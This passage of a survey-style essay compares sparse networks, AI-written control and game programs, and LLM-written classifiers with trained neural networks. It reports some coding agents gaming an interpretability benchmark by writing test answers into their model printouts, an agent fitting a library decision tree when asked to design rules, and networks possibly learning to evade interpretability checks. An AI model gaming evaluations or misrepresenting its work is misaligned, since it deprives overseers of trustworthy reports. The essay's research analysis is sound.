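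A second concern is that an interpretability tool used to shape a model can no longer provide an independent check on the finished model, which developers may want. Goodfire suggests using lightweight tools during training and different, more thorough ones at the end. This is like setting aside data for testing, but tools are harder to keep separate than data because, as Goodfire concedes, the most successful ones so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts. A network that learned to violate that assumption could evade both sets of tools. The company describes this separation and its other proposed solutions as hypothetical.

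Weight sparsity is less exposed to the objection because it doesn't rely on a detector, and a weight of zero transmits nothing. But training can still produce a network that uses its remaining weights in ways people can't follow. Gao and colleagues found that some concepts, especially in the harder tasks, were still spread over several units that also did other jobs. Their measure of success, the size of the circuit, can also be gamed in the same way as a probe. Drori made his circuits smaller by replacing removed units with zeros, and later suspected that this had made them less faithful.

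### The cost at the frontier

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models, so they are very far from keeping pace on equal total compute. If the price of computing halves every two years, a developer with a fixed budget could afford a sparse model about 13 to 20 years after a dense model of the same ability.

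Better methods could narrow the gap. For instance, many units in the sparse models end up doing nothing, and the training program still calculates a gradient for every weight, including those it is about to set to zero. But some of the inefficiency comes from the chips. Modern processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion with its other circuits. Gao and colleagues argue that even chips built for sparse networks couldn't fully close the gap, because they would need extra space for wiring that can connect any number to any other. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

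One of the two less compute-intensive uses they propose is to build sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. The long-list mistake suggests that some patterns carry over. It may also be possible to study dense models directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that the neurons of ordinary language models already provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. If so, developers may be using extra compute to solve a smaller problem than they thought.

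The other proposal is to explain only part of a frontier model's behavior. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with simple bridges that convert the internal numbers of one model into those of the other. When they changed a sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with the other type of mark. A similar change to a unit that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They suggest training a bridged model on a narrow but important range of behavior, such as deception. This would take far less compute than training a sparse model of all the dense model's behavior, but a developer would first have to check how well its account of deception carried over to the dense model, since the effect was strong in one of these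 tests and weaker in the other.

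## Can AI-written programs match trained networks in control and games?

Sparse training makes networks easier to understand but takes far more computation. A program written by a coding agent takes little computation to run, and people can read it from the start, so the main doubt is how well it performs. Games and simulated machines are good tests of this because a program and a network can attempt the same task, and the task has a built-in score.

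Most of the experiments compare scores after an equal number of environment steps, where a step is one action and the environment's response. The baseline is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a neural network's policy through many small changes. Programs written by language models have often matched or beaten PPO when given the same number of steps, but results on other measures are more mixed.

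### A perfect score at Breakout

Weng's agent in *Learning Beyond Gradients* was Codex running on GPT-5.4. Its first Breakout program, which predicted where the ball would land, scored 99. The program divided the ball's height above the paddle by its falling speed to get the number of steps until it landed, then multiplied that number by its sideways speed to get the horizontal distance. For example, a ball 60 pixels above the paddle that falls 3 pixels and moves 2 to the right at each step lands 20 steps later, 40 pixels to the right. If the predicted path hit a side wall, the program reflected it.

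Better tuning raised the score to 387, but the ball then got trapped in the repeating path described earlier. Weng points out that a person might have kept improving the accuracy of the returns, which was no longer the problem. Codex's rule makes the paddle aim slightly wrong after 1,024 steps without a point. It shifts the predicted landing point by +12, −12, +6 and then −6 pixels, changing the offset every 256 steps, so the ball hits a different part of the paddle and leaves at a different angle. The rule raised the score to 507.

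The next problem was that the paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls. Codex made it aim for where such a ball would be three steps later, and the score rose to 839. The last 25 points took more experiments, many of which didn't help. The deliberate error had been pulling the paddle away when only a few bricks were left, so Codex finally reduced that error as the ball came close. It also corrected for a one-step delay in the paddle's movement. The program then scored 864, the maximum, in each of three test games.

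No network can beat that score at any budget, so the program keeps pace on best score at Breakout. The later version, which works from the screen image, reached 864 after 14,504 steps, but Weng warns against calling this learning from scratch. Codex had already worked out the strategy with the version that reads the game's memory, and the 14,504 steps cover only the change of input.

### Walking with the help of a simulator

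Ant is a four-legged robot with eight joints in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning. Codex began with a gait in which every joint follows a repeating wave and the left and right legs move in opposition. It then added corrections for when the robot turned off course. The best version of the gait scored 3,162.

Codex then gave the controller short-range planning. At each step, the controller tries dozens of small variations on the gait in its own copy of the simulator and carries out the first action of the best one. With planning, the best episode scored 6,146, and the controller averaged 6,006 over five episodes when Weng reran it. A similar combination of gait and planning averaged 11,836.7 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Weng describes both results as in the range of common deep reinforcement learning scores.

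The planning makes these comparisons uneven. A network trained with PPO calculates each action from the current observation, whereas Codex's controller can simulate the consequences before acting. One intermediate version tried 48 variations of eight steps each, so it simulated 384 steps for every step it took. Weng's log includes only the steps taken, so five test episodes of 1,000 steps each added 5,000 to the total, although the controller would also have simulated about 1.9 million.

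The method also needs an accurate simulator, which a robot on rough ground wouldn't have. Although anyone can read the gait and the planning procedure, the only reason for a particular movement may be that it scored best in the simulator.

### Fifty-seven Atari games

For a broader test, Weng ran the agent on each of 57 Atari games, three times with the screen image as input and three times with the game's memory, for a total of 342 runs. Nobody gave the agents hints along the way. Scores are again relative to human testers, with random play at 0%.

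After about a million steps, the median across the games was 32% for the programs that used the image and 26% for those that used memory, clearly ahead of PPO. By about 9.7 million steps the medians had risen to 81% and 59%, but two standard versions of PPO had overtaken them, reaching roughly 88% and 92% at ten million.

Weng also reports a median of 83% when he uses the better input for each game, compared with 80% and 98% for the two versions of PPO. Using the best of six runs for each game raises the median to 118%, but choosing runs after seeing their scores favors Codex, and Weng doesn't offer this as a strict comparison.

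PPO is also far from the strongest trained program. Rainbow and MuZero Reanalyze, two of the programs compared earlier, reached medians of 231% and 731% with 200 million frames of play, ten times Weng's limit. The test conditions may have differed, but the gap is so large that the written programs probably don't keep pace on best score across Atari as a whole. The results also varied by game. Codex's programs did relatively well at Tennis, Skiing and Asterix, while PPO was much stronger at Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner.

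The programs had particular trouble with Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything. One run reached 400 points by playing back 86 macro-actions (short preset sequences of moves) while almost ignoring what was on the screen. Weng had switched off the random repetition of actions that some Atari tests include, so the same moves led to the same result. A small change in timing would probably ruin the route. Anyone can read the list of moves, but it contains no strategy that would help in another room. Weng calls this a boundary case and thinks such games need programs that can plan a route and recover from mistakes.

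### Flow control under stricter rules

Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem ran a more controlled comparison in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026). Active flow control means using devices such as jets or heaters to change how a fluid moves, for example to reduce drag. The researchers used 13 simulated tasks and gave the agent the same number of simulator steps as reinforcement learning. Steps still counted if the agent abandoned a poor controller partway through a test. They banned neural networks, hidden information about the simulator, and the use of simulator copies to look ahead. These restrictions would have ruled out Weng's Ant controller.

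The best AI-written controller for each task outscored the best of three reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) on eight tasks, tied on two and scored lower on three. In a simulated turbulent channel, the best written controller reduced drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the best network.

The channel controller is short enough to describe in full. At each point on a wall, it measures two components of the flow's velocity and converts each to a number of standard deviations from that wall's average. If û is the component along the channel and v̂ is the other, the signal is

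s = 0.21û − 0.26v̂

The controller averages each signal with its neighbors, subtracts the wall's mean so that the actions on each wall cancel out, and limits the result to between −0.30 and 0.30. Garnier and colleagues tested the controller's parts by removing them. The score fell to 0.02–0.05 without the conversion to standard deviations and to 0.10–0.16 without the û term. These tests support the explanation that the controller responds to local differences in the flow rather than its overall speed.

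Another controller steadies a thin film of liquid running down a surface. Its sensors are upstream of where the film must be smooth, so an immediate response would come too early. The controller summarizes the shape of each passing wave and acts on it 11 steps later. When the researchers doubled the number of jets from five to ten, the agent kept this structure and changed a few numbers, including the delay, which became eight steps. After about 500 episodes of adjustment, the new controller beat the best network.

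Some parts of these programs are harder to interpret. The controllers' structure is designed, but many of their numbers come from search. The film controller multiplies one measure of wave shape by 0.9217264, and Garnier and colleagues warn readers not to treat such coefficients as a physical model. The controller for reducing drag on a cylinder multiplies all the sensor readings by a learned list of weights.

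The cylinder was also one of the three tasks on which a network scored better. When the researchers gave the agent measurements from the whole flow instead of a few sensors, its best score fell from −0.12 to −0.33. They suspect that the additional information gave it too many possible controllers to explore. This could be a serious limitation on tasks where the useful information is spread over thousands of inputs. However, in tests five times as long as the original episodes, the written controller and the SAC policy remained stable, while the PPO policy did not.

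The results also depended on the agent. On the seven smaller tasks, average normalized scores ranged from 0.50 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 1.13 for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Garnier and colleagues thank OpenAI for support during the experiments, so a replication by an independent group would be useful.

### Writing the structure and fitting the numbers

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, divide the work deliberately. For simulated robots, a language model writes formulas for useful quantities, such as the angle of the body or the difference between two legs. A separate program then searches for weights that turn those quantities into commands for the motors. If φ is the list of quantities, o the observation, t the time and W the table of weights, the action is

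a = W φ(o, t)

after scaling and limits. The search for W changes the weights at random and keeps the changes that improve the score, so it needs no gradient.

For Atari games, the language model writes the whole program, including the numbers. It receives a record of each game and then revises the code, for up to 20 games. One Pong program moved the paddle toward the ball's current height and stopped when it was within 8 pixels. The record showed the paddle arriving late, so the model changed the program to aim for the ball's height five steps later and stop within 4 pixels. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game, out of a possible 21.

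These programs beat PPO on all six Atari games tested when PPO had 100,000 steps. Most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000. When PPO had 20 million steps, it won at Pong, Breakout and Freeway, but the programs were still ahead on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby.

Two features of the experiment qualify this result. The programs received a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities, which existing software had extracted from the screen. A network that starts from pixels must first learn to find the ball. Ahmed and colleagues also scored each run by its best single game. If 20 equally good programs differed only by luck, the best would on average score almost two standard deviations above their mean. The same rule would also raise PPO's scores, since PPO plays many more games, but it makes the scores a poor guide to typical play.

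The programs still worked fairly well when the rules changed. Ahmed and colleagues wrote three controllers for Flappy Bird, where a bird flies through gaps between pipes, and then altered the physics in eight ways. All three kept the bird alive without changes under stronger gravity, added drag, a mid-game increase in gravity and narrower gaps. Adjusting the numbers in their code helped in most of the other cases, but not when gravity was reversed, which required different code.

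For the MuJoCo robots, Ahmed and colleagues compared their controllers mainly with other programs written by language models, not with PPO. The HalfCheetah controller scored 3,959 and ran 213 meters. The Ant controller scored 1,004. Ant usually earns about one point per step for staying upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps would score nearly as much. The humanoid robot ended slightly behind where it started. Weng's controllers scored about three times as much on HalfCheetah and six times as much on Ant. Planning probably explains part of the difference, although Weng's agent also had many more chances to revise its code.

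### When a language model is enough

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, studied when a language model can replace reinforcement learning. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the observations and actions, along with the code that calculates the reward. In each round, the model wrote ten programs, and the researchers ran them all and showed it the best one. This method equaled or beat the best reinforcement learning algorithm on 15 of 19 tasks, and on 11 of them it needed less than a tenth as many steps.

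The count of 15 includes two grid tasks that neither method solved. In these, the player got a reward for reaching the goal only after visiting two special squares in the right order, and neither method discovered this rule. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill explained it in words, the language model wrote a program that followed it. This is a practical advantage over PPO, which is harder to give hints to, but it requires a person to do part of the work.

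All four losses came on MuJoCo robots, where an action is a set of forces on joints. The model did well with simulated robot arms, where an action sets how far the hand moves, and in simulations of insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and highway traffic. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill conclude that a language model is enough when it has some prior knowledge of the task or of a suitable method and can reason about the actions in words. They expect it to struggle if the reward comes from a neural network, because it could then learn little from the code about what earns points.

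Knowing a suitable method can be enough even in an unfamiliar environment. In random grids where the model hadn't been told what the squares did, its programs estimated the effects from experience and chose a route with a standard planning algorithm. The joint forces may be a smaller barrier than they seem, because they require exact numbers more than new ideas. One of the four losses was in balancing a pole on a cart, and Ahmed and colleagues scored 1,000 on a MuJoCo version of that task by using a search to choose the weights. The two teams used different language models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

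### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, writes programs for practical use as well as for research. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any new version. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, along with some others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes edits to the first program. AlphaEvolve applies them, runs the scoring function and stores the new program. It repeats this cycle, often thousands of times, and keeps a varied collection of programs so that it doesn't refine only one idea.

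In Flint's terms this is search, but over code instead of weights. High-scoring code can still be hard to follow. Novikov and colleagues say engineers can have another language model grade a program's simplicity and add that grade to the program's score. This resembles Hubinger's suggestion of putting an interpretability tool into the training objective, and it has a similar weakness.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centers. VentureBeat describes the problem as stranded resources. If a machine has 32 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, four jobs that each need 4 cores and 32 gigabytes will fill the memory and leave 16 cores idle. According to the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), AlphaEvolve developed a rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. It tested candidate rules in a simulator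 built from records of past workloads, and Google then deployed the resulting rule across all its machines.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The company also values the rule because engineers can interpret it, debug it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. These are good reasons to prefer code to a learned policy in a system that so much else depends on. If jobs start piling up on the wrong machines, an engineer can trace the ranking and correct it, whereas a network might need retraining.

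However, the announcement gives no score for a network trained to do the same job, so the 0.7% shows that an AI-written rule can improve a heavily used system, but not that it beats a learned policy. Scheduling also suits written code because the inputs are already numbers with clear meanings, and Google could test each candidate automatically. Beyer (2026), a Google Cloud manager, announced in July that all of the company's cloud customers could now use AlphaEvolve, though they too must start with an algorithm and a way to measure improvement.

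### What equal step counts leave out

Counts of environment steps leave out the computation that the language model uses to read logs and write code, as Weng acknowledges. Garnier and colleagues found that Codex cost an average of $11.90 per task. On the liquid-film task it processed 21 million tokens of stored input, mostly because an agent rereads its earlier work. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours to test one program, so 1,000 such tests would take 100,000 compute-hours. None of these figures includes training the language model. A company that already pays for a coding agent can reasonably ignore that training, but a comparison of the total compute used by design and by search has to include it, because search produced the agent.

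The language model also has knowledge from its training, while PPO starts with random weights. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that Gemini could reproduce the published map of a standard maze without internet access, so they replaced the map. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports a similar case from a test in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the weights of small networks directly. For the LunarLander task, Claude named a controller published with the task and converted it into a network. Its best network scored 260.6, close to the 266.1 that PPO reached after ten million steps, but the published controller alone scored 256.6.

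Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill acknowledge that the comparison is unequal. They asked how far prior knowledge can replace experience, and they note that practitioners can choose either method. This is a fair defense for ordinary engineering, where relearning what is already known has no value in itself, but the comparison is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has written about.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) offers some evidence on unfamiliar games. Language models wrote programs that solved 99% of the test cases when the researchers set no restrictions on the code. The programs solved only 40% when the model had one attempt and the code couldn't simulate or search ahead. The models therefore didn't need to be familiar with a game to write a successful program, but to do this well they needed revisions, lookahead or both. The comparison doesn't show which mattered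 more, because the researchers removed both together.

Reinforcement learning has some hidden advantages. Researchers usually run PPO with settings that other people tuned in earlier experiments, and the step count leaves out that tuning. The flow-control study also banned the agent from using lookahead, which can work very well when a simulator is available.

Later studies have made the comparison stricter in other ways. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests both kinds of policy on random seeds set aside for evaluation and withholds the results from the coding agent, so it can't adjust its program to suit the test. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) compares a coding agent with an exhaustive search through programs, both using the same small programming language, so the agent's contribution can be separated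 from the benefit of a language well suited to the task.

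## Can AI-written models match black boxes at prediction?

Rudin's evidence suggests that readable models can often match black boxes on tables of meaningful facts, but her algorithms search through conditions that people supply. A language model can write new conditions using subject knowledge from its training data. These conditions might improve readable models on tables and extend them to text, chess positions and images.

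AI-written rules have so far done about as well as the best conventional rule learners on tabular data, and usually much better on text. Code written by language models has also come close to neural networks at judging chess positions and recognizing small images. In chess, though, the networks kept improving with more data after the code had stopped improving.

### Writing one rule at a time

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, introduce CLIPPER, a modification of SLIPPER, a rule-learning program from 1999. Both build a set of if-then rules one at a time, and after each rule they give more weight to the training examples that the rules so far get wrong. CLIPPER uses a language model to write each new rule, whereas SLIPPER finds it by a conventional search through possible conditions.

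One task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In a run with 250 training examples, 60 of the people did. CLIPPER's default is the more common answer, so it starts by predicting that no one earns more than $50,000. It then reweights the examples so that high earners and everyone else each make up about half of the total weight. Next it draws 100 examples, favoring those with more weight, and shows them to the language model along with the feature names. The model then writes a short Python function that tests for a combination of conditions.

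CLIPPER runs this function on all 250 examples. It adds up p, the weight of the high earners that the rule covers, and q, the weight of the other people it covers. The rule's own weight is

α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε)), with ε = 1/(2n)

where n is the number of training examples. The small number ε keeps α finite when p or q is zero.

In the first round, the model tested four candidate rules with a tool that reports p and q. It chose the rule that selects married people aged 30 or over who have at least a bachelor's degree and work at least 40 hours a week. It covered 17 high earners and 6 other people, which gave p = 0.1413 and q = 0.0158. With ε = 0.002, α is about 1.04.

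CLIPPER accepts a rule only if √p − √q is larger than it would be for a rule that treats everyone alike. Here the values were 0.25 and almost zero, so CLIPPER kept the rule. It then multiplied the weight of each of the 17 high earners by e^(−α), or 0.35, and the weight of each of the 6 others by e^α, or 2.8. After that, it rescaled all the weights to add up to one. This made the next sample more likely to include people whom the rule got wrong or didn't cover. In a later round, the model proposed a rule for married managers who work at least 40 hours. The high earners among them had more than twice the weight of the others, but CLIPPER rejected the rule because adjusting the default helped more.

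To classify a new person, CLIPPER starts with the default score and adds the weight of every rule that covers that person. In this run, the default started at about −0.57, so the first rule alone would raise a person's score to 0.47 and change the prediction to high income. The finished classifier is ordinary code and runs without a language model.

Building the classifier in rounds reduced its error. When Kumar and colleagues asked the same language model for a complete classifier in one go, the average error with 1,200 training examples was 24.8%, compared with 22.4% for the step-by-step version.

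### How the rules compare on tables

The main test used seven datasets on subjects such as rearrest, loan repayment and customers leaving a telephone company. CLIPPER's average error was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4% with 1,200 training examples and both programs limited to samples of 100 in each round. CLIPPER also had a lower average error at the other eight training sizes. Its rule sets stayed short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the version and the amount of data, although one run produced 74.

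SLIPPER can search all 1,200 examples instead of a sample, however, which lowered its error to 22.0%. In development tests, showing the language model 200 or 400 examples at a time made its rules slightly worse, apparently because it is bad at counting over long lists. Kumar and colleagues instead used SLIPPER's search to find the best single condition for each feature and added these conditions to the prompt as hints, which lowered CLIPPER's error to 21.7%. With 2,000 examples, SLIPPER was ahead again, with an error of 21.3% compared with CLIPPER's 21.6%. The most accurate version of CLIPPER therefore uses search to find good thresholds and the language model to combine them.

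Kumar and colleagues didn't compare CLIPPER with any strong black box, such as a large random forest or TabPFN. All the conventional methods they tested were interpretable, and one of them, a sum of 15 one-question trees, also reached 21.7%. Their results show that a language model can write rules about as good as those from a good rule learner. To judge whether such rules match black boxes, we still have to rely on the earlier evidence about interpretable models in general. The loan data are from the FICO competition, where the black boxes were right about 70% to 73% of the time. With hints and 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER was right about 70% of the time, but the two experiments used different training and test sets, so the comparison is rough.

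The averages also don't show that there was little to predict in some tables. In the stroke table, always answering "no" gives an error of 4.9%, and no method did noticeably better.

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents and asked them for a short set of readable rules. OpenAI's Codex, running a model called Sol, had an average error of 20.7% with only 250 examples. According to the logs, it installed a standard machine learning library in 10 of its 24 runs, and in one of them it fitted a decision tree and copied the tree out as if-then rules. When the researchers repeated the runs and explicitly prohibited this, the error rose to 22.9%. Three other agents also used a library in a few runs but did worse, so using one doesn't reliably produce good results. Still, the strongest agent got its best results by searching for a readable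 model, as Rudin does, rather than designing one.

### What the feature names contribute

A language model can use the fact that education tends to raise income, while SLIPPER treats "education" as a meaningless label. To see how much this knowledge matters, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of features, categories and classes, and the titles of the tables, with codes such as "a01" and left the numbers unchanged.

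With 250 training examples, removing the names raised CLIPPER's average error over eight tables from 22.7% to 23.8%. Error rose by 2 to 3.5 percentage points for income, rearrest, departing customers and drinking water, and fell slightly for college attendance and strokes. SLIPPER, which is unaffected by names, had an error of 23.0% with samples of the same size. Without the names, the language model was therefore slightly worse than conventional search, even though it had a tool for checking its rules against the full data. Its advantage seems to come from knowing the subject rather than from a general skill at finding patterns in numbers.

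The test doesn't separate the model's general knowledge from its memory of these particular tables. The tables have been public for years, and the model may have read analyses of them during training. Disguising the names would make it harder for the model to recognize a famous data set, as well as to know what the columns mean. A company with a new table could still benefit from the model's general knowledge, but the benefit might be smaller than in this test.

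Wentworth pointed out that a model's calculations don't use its labels. But the language model that writes the rules does use them, so a misleading column name could make the rules less accurate as well as confuse readers.

### New kinds of model, graded by a language model

CLIPPER writes one classifier at a time, but in *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to invent new types of model that could learn from any table of data. Each type is a Python class that can fit data, make predictions and print a description of what it learned. An agent edits the class, tests it for accuracy and interpretability, records both results and tries another idea. Nine runs of this loop with Claude Code and Codex produced 467 working model types.

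The accuracy test used 65 tables, with at most 1,000 examples and 50 features from each. Singh and colleagues ranked the models by error on each table, averaged each model's ranks, and rescaled the averages so that lower is better and 1 is the worst possible. Unlike CLIPPER's tests, this one included strong black boxes, such as TabPFN, a random forest and a neural network.

For interpretability, another language model, GPT-4o, saw only the printed description and had to answer questions about the model. Suppose the description is

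y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

and the question asks for the prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other features are zero. The right answer is 5.97. Other questions ask which feature matters most, or what input would produce a given output. The agents worked with 43 such tests, and Singh and colleagues kept back another 157 for the final scores.

| Model | Accuracy rank (lower is better) | Interpretability tests passed |
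|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM (invented by Claude Code) | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (invented by Codex) | 0.36 | 80% |
| Four-leaf decision tree (written by Claude Code) | 0.59 | 71% |

HingeEBM seems to predict nearly as well as the best black box, but the easy-to-read equation it prints is a simplified version of the model. HingeEBM first fits a set of bent lines, then, if enough error remains, trains a second predictor to correct it. The equation leaves out the second predictor and replaces each bent line with a straight one.

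Singh and colleagues demonstrate this on data where the true effect of x₂ has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below it. HingeEBM printed

y = 1.97x₀ + 0.52x₁ + 1.54x₂ − 0.12

If x₂ is −2 and the other features are zero, a reader of this equation would expect about −3.2. The true value is −0.6, and the hidden predictor should bring the model's actual output close to that. In Flint's terms, the printout is a simple story that isn't accurate. Its heading, "Ridge Regression", is also the name of a different method.

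Of the ten models that Singh and colleagues highlight, four of the five most accurate make predictions using a part that they don't print. In HingeEBM this part is an additive model, whose curves could be plotted, but in others it is a random forest or a set of boosted trees. The four-leaf decision tree has no hidden part, but it was far less accurate than TabPFN. These results are therefore weak evidence that a fully readable model can match the best black boxes. The high interpretability scores may partly reflect the tests, which use artificial data from fairly simple formulas, so the printed equation can be nearly complete.

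Some agents also cheated more directly by writing answers to the 43 tests into the printed descriptions. Their models scored much lower on the reserved tests, which exposed the cheating. HingeEBM's score fell to 50% when a newer language model, GPT-5.4, did the grading.

Singh and colleagues did not test their models with people. They aimed to make models that AI agents can use, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how well their scores reflect what a person would understand. Several agents produced better analyses of 13 real data sets when they had access to the new models, but a language model graded those analyses too.

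### Rules for text

Text has no columns, so a conventional rule learner usually receives a list of the words in each document and tests whether particular words are present. A language model can read the document and write more flexible conditions. CLIPPER often writes regular expressions, patterns that match text of a certain form, such as a number followed by "-year-old".

Kumar and colleagues tried this on two collections of spam and three of review sentences from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp. With 750 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER and 21.3% for the best other conventional method, a type of decision tree. Most of the gain came from choosing better words, since CLIPPER's error rose only to 16.4% when it was limited to testing for individual words. CLIPPER can't have relied entirely on remembered labels, because it also did best on a collection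 of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the language model's training ended, with an error of 6.9% against SLIPPER's 8.4%.

These are large improvements over other readable models, but CLIPPER still got about a quarter of the IMDb sentences wrong. Kumar and colleagues didn't test a neural network on these sentences. A language model that read each sentence directly would probably make far fewer mistakes, because a review can praise a film without using any of the words in a rule.

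Written rules worked well for extracting values such as a patient's age or sodium level from medical notes, but poorly for deciding which of 55 medical calculators a doctor would need. On extraction, CLIPPER's rules, typically about a dozen lines each, scored 93.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong and missed answers. Rules that people had developed with Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, scored 95.3. On choosing a calculator, with about 3,300 training notes, CLIPPER was right only 28.5% of the time and SLIPPER 30.9%. Guessing would be right less than 2% of the time, so the rules captured some of what identifies the right calculator, but most of it evidently didn't fit into a few patterns. Ages and sodium levels are easier because doctors write them in only a few ways.

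### Writing features for raw inputs

*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) presents LeaPR, a method in which the language model writes features rather than a whole classifier. Each feature is a function that turns a raw input into a single number, and decision trees learn how to combine the features. One chess feature adds up the value of White's pieces and subtracts the value of Black's. Without such features, a tree has to test one square at a time, and the contents of a single square barely help predict who is winning.

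The better of their two procedures writes features as the tree grows. It repeatedly finds the leaf that accounts for the most error and shows the language model the questions that lead to it, with some of the leaf's positions and their correct evaluations. The model suggests features that might separate those positions, and the program tries each one and splits the leaf with whichever works best. Early features tend to be general, like the count of material, but later ones can be quite specific, such as a measure of how close each side's pawns are to becoming queens, with extra weight for pawns that no enemy pawn can stop. After up to 1,000 rounds, Poesia and Sampaio use all the selected features to train a random forest of 500 trees.

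The table gives the best LeaPR score on each of four tasks. Comparing these scores with those of a random forest trained on the raw squares or pixels shows how much the written features added.

| Task | Forest on raw input | Best LeaPR model | Systems with neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-written text (F1) | not tested | 98.8 | 98.1 and 99.0 |
| Choosing the same chess move as Stockfish | 14.5% | 33.5% | 30.3% and 58.5% |
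| Recognizing handwritten digits | 95.6% | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| Recognizing pictures of clothing | 88.3% | 88.5% | 90.9% |

At detecting AI-written text, LeaPR almost equaled Ghostbuster, a detector that uses language models, and beat a fine-tuned network called RoBERTa. One of its most useful features is the share of quotation marks that are curly. Human writers in this collection nearly always used one style of quotation mark throughout, while the AI-written texts often mixed them. This feature works well on the test data, but it could fail if a word processor converted all the quotation marks to one style. The neural detectors may rely on equally fragile clues, but people can see which clues LeaPR uses.

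### Chess with more data

Both neural scores for chess come from the same kind of network, a transformer with 270 million weights. Poesia and Sampaio trained it on 50 million positions, and it chose the same move as Stockfish 30.3% of the time. LeaPR reached 33.5% with 200,000 positions. An earlier team trained such a transformer on 500 million positions, and it reached 58.5%.

LeaPR's forests, by contrast, gained almost nothing from training on more than 200,000 positions. This is the pattern Sutton describes, except that a machine supplied the built-in knowledge. On the measures of keeping pace, LeaPR is well ahead when data are scarce but well behind on the best score reached at any budget.

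The choice of measure also matters within LeaPR. Another version, with features from an older language model, was the most accurate at estimating each side's chance of winning, slightly better than the transformer with 50 million positions. But it chose Stockfish's move only 17.2% of the time. A player has to compare positions that differ by one move, and features that separate winning positions from losing ones may hardly differ between those positions.

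### Images

The digit and clothing datasets contain small grayscale images, each from one of ten classes. On the digits, LeaPR's best error was 3.1%, about two and a half times the best network's 1.2%. On the clothing, the written features improved on raw pixels by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Poesia and Sampaio gave the language model only names such as "digit 5", never the pictures, so it had to guess what would distinguish them. Some of its ideas were good. For example, to separate 8s from 5s, it counted the loose ends of the pen strokes, since a 5 has loose ends and an 8 is made of closed loops. A model that could see its mistakes might do better.

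Poesia and Sampaio also trained LeaPR on photographs of land birds and water birds, most of them in their usual surroundings. It correctly classified every land bird photographed against land, but only 84% of those photographed against water. When it mistook one land bird for a water bird, two of the three most influential features measured green vegetation. The language model had also written a feature for the bird's color, but the forest of decision trees made little use of it. Relying on the background is the same kind of mistake as the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable", and the written descriptions of the features make it easy to recognize.

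However, finding those three features required a post-hoc explanation. Each feature is readable, but nobody can follow by hand how LeaPR combines them across 500 trees. Its larger models also contain up to 50,000 lines of feature code, which may be too much for people to understand even if every function is clear.

### Where written programs fall behind

Photographs of everyday objects are much harder to classify than small gray digits. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng doubts that pure Python can solve ImageNet because he thinks his method can do only what code can express. He considers this most limiting in complex perception and in tasks that require generalizing over a long series of steps. His agent did write a program that plays a first-person shooting game from the screen image using standard image-processing functions, so the limit doesn't rule out all vision programs written in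 code. The program averaged 557 points over ten games, though he gives no network's score for comparison. A game draws its monsters from a limited set of pictures, whereas two photographs of the same breed of dog may have hardly any pixels in common.

Poesia and Sampaio identify a more specific weakness in LeaPR, which is that each feature works directly from the raw input and can't use other features. A deep network builds its features in layers, typically from edges to textures to parts of objects. Ordinary programs can have layers too, and Flint's definition of a comprehensible artifact requires them. But to write the middle layers of a dog recognizer, an agent would have to work out which intermediate shapes to detect and define each in code. Training finds useful intermediate quantities without anyone defining them, and people often have no name for what it finds.

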